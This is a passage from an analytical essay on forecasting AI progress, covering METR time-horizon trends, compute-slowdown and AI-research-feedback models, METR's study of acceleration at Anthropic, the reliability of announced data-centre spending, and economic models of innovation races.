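*METR Time Horizons* interprets the January release as showing growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning from a small base, and once it is a sizeable share of their total compute, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total.

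The opposite view is that horizons should grow faster than exponentially. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* presents the argument that a model which has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should need little more to do so over several months. Each doubling would then be easier than the one before.

If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting at 89 days, the wait for a 167-hour time horizon would fall from about 300 days to 265, and ten doublings would take 580 days instead of 890. Whether doubling times are shrinking therefore matters little for a forecast of next year, but a lot for one of the 2030s. An ordinary exponential fitted METR's original data much better than a curve that accelerates in this way, but those data ended in March 2025.

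The definition of "a month of work" matters at least as much. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, its horizon must rise another four- to sixfold. That adds six to eight months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and 13 to 17 months if it doubles every 196 days.

METR's human times also come from people new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same software problems, and that AI models performed about as well as expected from the newcomers' times. A task that takes an experienced maintainer a month might therefore correspond to a horizon of 5 to 18 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach that level 9 to 17 months after reaching a one-month horizon.

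Automatic scoring also misses some of the standards that real work must meet. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a software benchmark's tests. In the 2025 paper, AI also did worse on messier tasks, but its performance on them improved at a similar pace. This suggests that messiness delays when AI can do a given kind of work but does not slow the trend.

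### What if compute grows more slowly?

Time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially for years, so extrapolating the trend in time horizons may implicitly assume that compute will keep growing as before. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) state this assumption explicitly and examine how slower compute growth would affect time horizons.

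Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency, one of its two factors, improves as developers run experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The positive constant λ sets how much extra experiments help. A larger β means that each further improvement is harder to find. After a while, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

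Extra chips therefore help twice, once in training and once through better methods. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, and the horizon follows a power law in effective compute, the model reduces to a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means doublings per year. If compute had been growing fourfold a year (two doublings) while the horizon doubled every seven months, a slowdown to twofold a year (one doubling) would mean the horizon doubled every 14 months.

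Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the projected arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029, on the simple trend, to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays demanding targets more because more of the progress towards them falls after it begins. For example, a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 that doubles every four months until the start of 2028, and every eight months afterwards, passes 167 hours in mid-2027, before the slowdown. It reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of work, about eight months later than it would have without the slowdown. If the model also has to succeed 80% of the time, and 80% horizons are a fifth as long, the delay is about 17 months.

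This example also shows that the published four-year delay depends heavily on the seven-month doubling time. If the faster trend since 2024 continued, models would reach a one-month horizon before OpenAI's projected slowdown could have much effect.

To test the rule, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their training methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. Horizon rose with compute along similar, roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the comparison covered only two families. The team calls the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

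The main weakness is the assumption that only experimental compute improves algorithms. The basic equation leaves out research labour, whether by people or by AI. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. An appendix adds labour to the equation. The original result still holds if labour and compute slow down together, but the delays shrink if AI supplies rapidly growing amounts of research labour just as compute slows.

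### Feedback from AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027, makes that labour central to its forecast. It also starts with METR's horizons, but extrapolates them against effective compute instead of calendar time. The model assumes that AI can do all of a leading developer's coding once it reaches a certain horizon. In the model, AI takes over part of the coding before then, and later improves at research judgement (choosing experiments and interpreting the results).

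These abilities speed up research, because faster coding and better judgement produce better algorithms from the same number of chips. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which makes the next AI system still more useful for research. Calendar time is an output of the calculation, so a doubling of the horizon that takes four months this year could take three months next year.

If AI does half of the work in a research project and people move to the other half, the project has in effect twice as much labour. If AI does 90% of the work, the project has ten times as much. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If progress depends equally on labour and experimental compute, growing with the square root of each, ten times the labour makes it 3.2 times as fast. Further improvements also get harder to find,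 so the gain could fade. The forecast depends heavily on how far labour can substitute for chips, and past data provide little evidence on this because AI did almost none of this work before 2025.

Models of this kind can give very different dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simplified version with eight parameters, which, according to METR, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Benjamin Todd instead extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on the share of research its models do, and found that automation could plausibly be almost complete by the end of 2027. The blogger thezvi quoted this extrapolation after METR's November study of Anthropic, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The share of research done by AI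 can't pass 100%, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, so the end of 2027 is probably too early for near-complete automation, even if the share keeps rising for some time.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study is the best public evidence on whether this feedback has begun. Its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages thezvi reproduces, they saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

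The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a gain that used to take a year would take 6.3 months (4.3 to 8 months across the interval). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

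METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speed-up in progress. That is a problem for the compute-slowdown model, in which progress speeds up only when compute growth does. The model's equation could still hold if experimental compute grew faster, but the simple rule could not, because it assumes that experimental and training compute grow together.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up but stresses that this figure is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If 80% is right and progress has doubled, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, when AI contributed less.

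Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents gave them little thought. A company also doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees if they all share the same chips.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. METR also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the rate in those years was 20% below normal, for instance, a 1.9-fold acceleration is only 1.5-fold compared with the normal rate.

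A forecaster shouldn't divide the 89-day doubling time by 1.9, because the two figures come from different tests and baselines, and a horizon trend that runs into 2026 already includes some of the recent acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of what the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

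The redactions matter most for forecasts of the next year. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The 1.9-fold estimate is therefore better evidence about the past year than about the next one.

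### When the best models are unreleased

METR's figures also show how much a forecaster with only public information can miss. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times the old rate with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR estimated 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models.

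Adding the unreleased models changes the central estimate by little compared with its error range, but it does affect the shape of the trend. With public models alone, as thezvi points out, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend. A lasting acceleration would roughly halve the time between milestones, whereas a single jump would leave later intervals as long as they used to be.

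A constant delay between training and release shifts every point in a public trend by the same amount, so the slope is still right, and a forecast of the next public milestone already includes the usual delay. If the delay changes, the slope will be wrong. Suppose two models finish training six months apart, and their developer releases the first after two months and the second after four. Outsiders see an eight-month interval and conclude that progress was 25% slower than it was.

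The public also underestimates how capable the best existing model is. If horizons double every four months, a developer that holds a model back for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may have an internal model with a horizon twice as long as any the public has seen. This matters particularly for the AI Futures Model, because the unreleased systems are the ones that help with AI research.

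Developers' public reports don't fully close the gap. METR compared Anthropic's August 2026 public report on the risks of its models with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A forecaster using public information should therefore allow for faster progress inside companies than their released models suggest. Anthropic's figures can't show how large this difference is at OpenAI or Google.

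### Can anyone measure the link between compute and capability?

Both the compute-slowdown model and the AI Futures Model depend on an estimate of how much capability a given increase in compute produces. Costa's preprint, whose evidence runs to 12 August 2026, shows that there is little public data on this. Of the 62 AI systems in its sample, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 systems with published weights have a compute estimate but no METR horizon, while most of the closed systems have a METR horizon but no compute estimate.

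Compute and horizons have both risen over time, as has everything else that improves models, so a line fitted to seven points may look convincing but could overstate the effect of compute. Suppose that the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year and training compute fivefold. Plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales will give a slope of about 0.74, even if much of the progress came from better algorithms. That slope implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon 5.5 times as long. If compute was responsible for only half of the growth, ten times the compute would make it only 2.3 times as long.

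The comparison within the Llama and Qwen families partly avoids this problem because it holds training methods fixed, but it can't show whether the same slope applies to the newest closed models. Seven systems in Costa's sample have both figures, and none is from 2026, so any statement about the link for current models is an extrapolation. The seven are also not a random selection, because developers decide whether to disclose compute.

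More horizon measurements from METR wouldn't give independent confirmation. Costa counts 71 substantive measurements in the sample, most of them test results, and 52 of these (73%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. Those 52 share tasks, scoring rules and a curve-fitting method, so one flaw could affect them all. Costa's sample is a selection, so the share could be different in a fuller one.

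A new version of METR's test can change the apparent speed of progress. For seven systems that METR measured on both versions, Costa found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months with no change in the models. The 95% interval for the 1.2 figure is 1.02 to 1.39, so the doubling time could barely change or could fall to five months. A forecaster who combined old and new measurements without adjusting for this would mistake an effect of the revision for faster progress.

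Too few systems have figures for both compute and capability for a fitted relationship between the two to convert a chip forecast into a precise capability date. Extrapolating horizons by calendar date doesn't require the missing compute figures, and it is the better method for the next year or so. But it can't be used to predict the effect of a chip shortage, so a forecast for 2030 has to rely on an assumption about compute that can barely be tested with public data.

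## How far can announced budgets and data centres be trusted as a guide to dates?

Announced spending is evidence of future compute because developers commit money well before the hardware arrives. Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. If that lag holds, hardware from the new contracts should start arriving during 2027.

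Turning a budget into a date takes several conversions, and many of the announced data centres open late or never.

### From dollars to a training date

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer announces a data centre that will cost $100 billion, including chips. The industry measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW), so we first need to know the cost per gigawatt.

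Anthropic will pay Broadcom about $161.2 billion over five years, before interest, to lease chips that Google designed. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, puts Broadcom's supply at about 3.5 GW from 2027. An earlier agreement was for more than 1 GW by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. The hardware costs roughly $46 billion per gigawatt if the leases cover only the later deal, or $36 billion if they cover both.

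The building is a further cost on top of the chips. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes the developer Cloudburst's planned 1.2 GW campus in Texas as a project of more than $10 billion. If that figure excludes the tenants' chips, the site costs at least $8 billion per gigawatt. A reasonable round figure for 2026 is therefore $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips.

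OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is a useful guide to how many chips a data centre of a given size can hold. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that it will hold 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, and Powerstack's *OpenAI's Texas pullback* gives its size as 1.2 GW. The midpoint of that range works out to about 375,000 chips per gigawatt.

| Step | Rate | Result for $100 billion |
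|---|---|---|
| Dollars to power | $50 billion per GW | 2 GW |
| Power to chips | 375,000 chips per GW | 750,000 chips |
| Chips to speed | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Construction | 12 to 18 months | Ready between January and July 2028 |
| Training | 90 days at 40% utilisation | 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, done between April and October 2028 |

An error in the assumed price changes the estimated size of the run but not its end date. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the same budget would pay for a run of 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP that ends on the same day.

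The construction time affects the date far more. The 12 to 18 months come from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which calls that range typical. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows two to three years for sites costing $10 billion to $30 billion. With that range, training would end between April 2029 and April 2030. Both estimates assume that work starts on the day of the announcement, but Knuhtsen and colleagues say that it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data centre.

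These are the earliest dates, because they are based on a single run using the whole site. Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for research, training and customers. If the run got only a fifth of the site, it would take 15 months to do the same amount of training.

### Did half of the data centres slip?

In 2026 many news outlets reported that about half of the US data centres due to open that year faced delay or cancellation (for example, Tangermann, *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*). If this were true, a forecaster should halve every announcement.

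The claim goes back to a February report by Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects. Sightline tracked at least 16 GW of large data centres due worldwide in 2026, across about 140 projects, and expected 30% to 50% of that capacity to be delayed beyond the end of the year. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report that only a third of the 12 GW due to open in the United States was under construction, according to Futurism (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues found that within days other outlets had turned this into a claim that half of all data centres were being cancelled.

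SemiAnalysis also disputes Sightline's data. By its count from satellite images, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, more than Sightline found for the entire country. SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. But SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, and the forecast's stability doesn't show that it is accurate.

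Sightline's figures don't fit together very well either. In February it saw no sign of construction for up to 11 of the 16 GW. If building takes at least a year, nearly 70% of the capacity would not be finished in 2026, a much larger share than Sightline itself forecast. Some sites may go up unusually fast, or Sightline may have missed construction that was already under way, as SemiAnalysis claims.

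The popular version is wrong, but Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree partly about which projects to count. Sightline started from announcements. SemiAnalysis leaves out projects it considers unlikely, and says that those with land, equipment on order and a grid connection are mostly on schedule.

The best available record for deciding how much to discount announcements is from 2025. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that developers planned to open 110 projects that year, of which 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates. If the two groups don't overlap, 64% kept to the original date. At that rate, about 1.3 GW of a 2 GW total spread across many sites would open on time. For a single site, the rate is better treated as a 64% chance of opening on time, and the forecast also needs an estimate of how long a delay would last.

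The 2025 rate may be too optimistic for 2027. According to Futurism, only about 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due in 2027 was under construction in spring 2026. Local opposition has also grown into a national issue. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that OpenAI says it will keep building after sweeping victories in November's elections for Democrats, several of whom had promised tighter scrutiny of data centres. The winners included the governor-elect of Texas, one of the world's fastest-growing regions for these sites.

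### How long do the delays last?

A data centre in New Jersey, built by DataOne for the cloud company Nebius, shows that even a fast project can miss its dates. In March 2025 DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in about four months. Suppliers delivered late, and then installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than building the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW were complete in January or February 2026, after 10 to 11 months. They call this very fast by the industry's standards, so most of the delay came from an overly optimistic plan.

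Oracle's campus in New Mexico was publicly scheduled to operate at the end of 2026 but has slipped by years. When its gas turbines could not get permits, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less, but these still needed gas from an unbuilt pipeline. The state had refused in March, before the switch, to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review of the route. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected 2029. A forecaster who had added a typical delay of a few months would have been far too early.

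It also helps to check how much of a site is due on the announced date. Cloudburst's campus will eventually draw 1.2 GW, but the company promised only 50 MW for 2026. Anyone who counted the whole campus as 2026 capacity would have overstated it by a factor of 24, and might later have reported the other 1.15 GW as delayed when it was never promised for that year.

Some plans fall through for reasons unrelated to construction. According to Powerstack, OpenAI and Oracle discussed enlarging the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW, but gave up because of disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own needs. Meta quickly showed interest in the space. If Meta takes it, the expansion could still bring forward a large training run, but by Meta rather than OpenAI.

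### How firm is the commitment?

Announcements differ in how much they would cost to abandon. This table puts the weakest first.

| Type | Example | What it can help to date |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent or press release | APR Energy's 400 MW campus in Texas, announced without a customer | Very little until construction starts |
| Multi-year target | OpenAI's 30 GW by 2030 | A company's ambitions, if money and demand allow |
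| Signed contract | Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 | Money owed, and delivery if the contract gives dates |
| Annual capex guidance | CoreWeave's $37–39 billion for 2026 | Hardware arriving within a year or so |
| Money spent | Anthropic's $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 | Capacity that already exists |

The order is approximate, since a contract that is easy to exit can be weaker evidence than guidance for the current year. Firmer evidence also tends to arrive later. Spending is the most reliable of the five, but by the time a company reports it, the chips may already be training a model.

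Capex guidance is what a company tells shareholders it expects to invest, usually over the current year. CoreWeave's figure, which Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports, covers data centres for all its customers, so adding it to those customers' own commitments would count some of the same chips twice. Altman has warned that chipmakers may be making a similar mistake, with several planning to sell to the same few AI companies.

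Anthropic's share prospectus, the S-1, shows how much contracts can vary. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon agreed minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays Nscale only as that company delivers. Most of the $41.3 billion agreement with Lambda can end if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building in time. From early 2027, Anthropic can leave its SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice, so a forecast for late 2027 shouldn't assume it will still have those chips.

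A contract that Anthropic can't leave obliges it to pay, but doesn't ensure that the supplier finishes on time. The October 2025 deal with Google will be an early test, because its gigawatt is due by the end of December 2026. The prospectus confirms that some of the Broadcom capacity came online during the year, but doesn't give the amount in gigawatts. Chip production has at least grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips to all customers in the third quarter, and Anthropic's deal was for up to a million.

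The total spending in Anthropic's prospectus is less helpful than the timing of that spending. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that a confidential draft showed at least $518 billion of planned spending, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The public version of 26 October left the total blank. By 10 November the figure was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The increase comes partly from larger contracts and partly from counting obligations through 2045 instead of over about a decade.

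Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, less than 8%, is due in the year to September 2027. That is still about four times Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in the first half of 2026, which points to a large expansion. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The rest is due too late to affect any model whose date a forecaster could sensibly try to predict today.

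### OpenAI's changing total

OpenAI has given several totals for its future spending, and they don't all cover the same thing.

| Date | Total | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | Up to $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure plans that Altman had spoken of |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Computing power, through 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing power, through 2030, with new cloud agreements |
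| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The first two figures come from Ekonomist. Its article *OpenAI'dan 800 milyar dolarlık revizyon* says that OpenAI made the cut amid worries about costs and revenue. The third comes from Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, and the fourth from a presentation OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the added word "infrastructure" may account for part of the 43% rise since February.

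These totals depend on sales forecasts. When OpenAI gave the $600 billion figure, it expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. That forecast had risen to $350 billion by the July presentation. If customers buy less than OpenAI expects, the computing budget will probably fall too.

A forecaster who accepted the full 43% would move her dates about five months earlier, which is a large change to base on one slide. This assumes that OpenAI's spending grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

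Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. The same $856 billion plan looks extravagant beside $600 billion and restrained beside $1.4 trillion. Anchoring can affect even people who don't believe the number. Suppose a forecaster counts the sites under construction and expects OpenAI to have 12 GW in 2030. She then reads that its target is 30 GW, thinks this is far too optimistic, and raises her forecast to 20 GW, although she has learned nothing new about the construction.

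A target is some evidence, because a company that wants 30 GW will try harder to raise the money than one that wants 10 GW. But how much it should change an estimate depends on how often the company has met similar targets. It helps to write down an estimate based on construction and spending before looking at the target.

### Is OpenAI ahead of Anthropic?

OpenAI's target comes from a spring 2026 memo, which Tangermann describes from Bloomberg's reporting. In it, OpenAI says that it had 1.9 GW in 2025 and plans 30 GW by 2030, while Anthropic had 1.4 GW and plans 7 or 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI concludes that its growth is "materially ahead and widening". The Anthropic figures therefore come from a rival with an interest in making the gap look large.

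The two plans also end three years apart. OpenAI would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year to go from 1.9 GW to 30 GW in five years, whereas Anthropic's plan needs 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold. If OpenAI grew at a constant rate from the end of 2025, it would have about 5.7 GW at the end of 2027, less than Anthropic would have. If it added the same number of gigawatts every year, it would have about 13 GW. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the 2030 target which company could start a larger run in 2028.

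OpenAI's 30 GW is also hard to reconcile with its budget. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the extra 28 GW would cost about $1.4 trillion, much more than the $856 billion in the July plan. Both figures could still hold, because partners finance much of the construction and OpenAI could pay for capacity that opens in 2030 over the following years. Reaching 30 GW would then depend on other companies' willingness to invest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW by 2030, according to Fakti.bg. That figure may include only capacity that uses Nvidia's chips, but it is a more cautious starting point than 30 GW.

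### Do larger budgets take longer to become hardware?

Epoch AI argues that growth in developers' computing power will slow down because each larger step takes longer to build. Its estimates of the lead time are:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
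| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Overall, a tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Nobody knows how profitable a thousandfold increase would be, so investors will fund a smaller step and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next. Longer construction therefore also delays the next funding decision.

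OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, that would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. If each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, each 2.2-fold step takes roughly four months longer than the last, because it is about a third of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. These delays accumulate, so over five steps the extra waits are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total.

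The result depends on investors waiting until each step is built before funding the next. If they fund the next step during construction, the waits overlap, and the trillion-dollar stock arrives less than two years late. The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is also uncertain. Epoch AI mentions eight months elsewhere in the essay and thinks four is plausible. At four months per tenfold increase, the total delay would be about 1.7 years.

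Anthropic's commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, before most of the new capacity could have earned anything, which suggests that some companies are not waiting for results before committing more. OpenAI's finances suggest the opposite. Stan reports that OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. Based on newer figures in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), it expects to use up only about $85 billion of that in the first two years. If the five-year total still holds, investors will see the results of 2026 and 2027 before OpenAI uses up the other $193 billion.

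Lead times also vary. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 GW, will probably take four to five years. The argument is also of little use for predicting the next model or two, because a developer can keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

Long lead times help with forecasts for 2030 and beyond. If a new chip factory takes at least four years to build, one not started by December 2026 can't supply chips for a training run before the end of 2030, whatever its owner announces in the meantime.

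### Checking a forecast from 2024

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, forecast that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. By 2030, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would be possible. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, 5 GW of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

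The date is consistent with the compute trend. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. At threefold a year, it would get there in early 2031. The scale of investment also looks right, since OpenAI and Anthropic each plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. But those budgets must also pay for research and serving customers, so either company may not spend that much on one training system.

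The power estimate is much harder to meet. With chips like those at Abilene, a 90-day run of that size would need about 69 GW. Extending the run to 8.6 months, Epoch AI's estimate of the longest worthwhile run, would cut this to about 24 GW, still nearly five times Belfield's figure. Better chips or lower-precision arithmetic would have to close that gap. Without them, a 24 GW system would cost about $1.2 trillion at 2026 prices, so Belfield's "hundreds of billions" would not be enough to train the model by 2030.

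## Does competition between private developers make releases come sooner?

Rivals can change how soon a developer wants to train a model, though money, chips and power still limit how soon it can. Economists have modelled races between firms for decades, mostly as competition for a patent.

### The economics of an innovation race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagines several identical firms looking for the same invention. Each decides at the start how much to spend, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. Spending buys a success rate h, which stays constant for as long as the firm keeps looking. If n firms work independently, their rates add up:

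expected time to the first success = 1 / (n × h)

A single firm with a success rate of 0.5 a year takes 24 months on average to succeed. With two such firms, the first success comes after 12 months on average, and the chance of a success within a year rises from 39% to 63%.

The 12 months is the expected wait until the first firm succeeds. Each firm's own expected time would still be 24 months if it kept working after the other firm succeeded. The first model of a given kind therefore comes sooner when OpenAI has a rival, but OpenAI's own model may not.

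Rivals also affect how much each firm spends. In Loury's model, firms commit their whole research budget in advance, so a new competitor lowers their chance of winning but not their costs, and each firm spends less. If that cut each firm's rate from 0.5 to 0.4 successes a year, two firms would expect the first success in 15 months, still sooner than the 24 months expected for one firm alone. Loury found that adding firms brings the first success forward, provided that extra spending by one firm causes only a small cut by the others.

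*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), a reply to Loury, instead assumes that firms pay for research year by year and stop when one of them wins. A new rival then reduces each firm's expected cost as well as its expected reward, and each firm spends more. If two firms each had a success rate of 0.6 per year, the first success would come after ten months on average. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they can move researchers to another project but must pay for much of their computing power whatever happens.

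If the success rate is constant, a firm that has been searching for two years is no closer to success than one that started today. This assumption may suit the search for a new training method, but it doesn't suit a training run, whose length the developer largely knows beforehand. The table compares a constant success rate with projects that take 20 to 28 months, with every length in that range equally likely.

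| Independent developers | First success at a constant rate | First finish if projects take 20–28 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 22.7 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 22 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 21.6 months |

A second developer brings the release forward by a year in one case and by about six weeks in the other, where the developers already know how to build the model. The 12-month figure therefore greatly overstates how much sooner competition would bring the release of such a model.

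### When more rivals don't help

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models a race in which firms can change their spending along the way and those that copy the winner also earn a reward. More rivals make every firm work faster if a perfect patent leaves copiers with nothing, but the result can reverse if copying is easy. In one of her examples, copiers earn as much as the inventor, and each of n firms gets 4/(n + 1)² of what a patent would be worth. Going from two firms to three cuts each firm's share from 44% to 25%. By her formula, the three firms together gain knowledge 10% to 16% more slowly than two would, so the invention comes later.

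AI seems to lie between these extremes. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Some of that catching up comes from independent research rather than copying, but a leader can't expect to be the only developer with a capability for long.

A shortage of chips or power can also cancel the benefit of a second developer. Suppose the supply is fixed and the newcomer takes half of the first firm's chips. If success rates are proportional to chips, each firm has a rate of 0.25 per year, and the expected wait is 24 months, the same as with one firm. If success rates grow with the square root of chips, each firm has a rate of about 0.35 per year, and the wait is 17 months. Splitting the chips causes the most delay when a release depends on a single very large training run, which takes twice as long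 on half as many chips.

Chips can also move to the leading developers. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), xAI could not use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic, which was struggling to free up computing capacity.

A developer that falls far behind may give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that economists have studied such discouraged laggards since the 1980s. If the laggard had little chance of being first anyway, its exit delays the expected first release only slightly. For example, if the leader's success rate is 0.5 per year and the laggard's is 0.1, the expected wait for the first success is 20 months with both competing and 24 months with the leader alone.

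Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have stopped competing at the frontier. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading. But both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and still have teams working on frontier models. In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge general-purpose model from Meta, but by October Meta was claiming that Muse Wonder had reached the frontier.

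### Trading caution for speed

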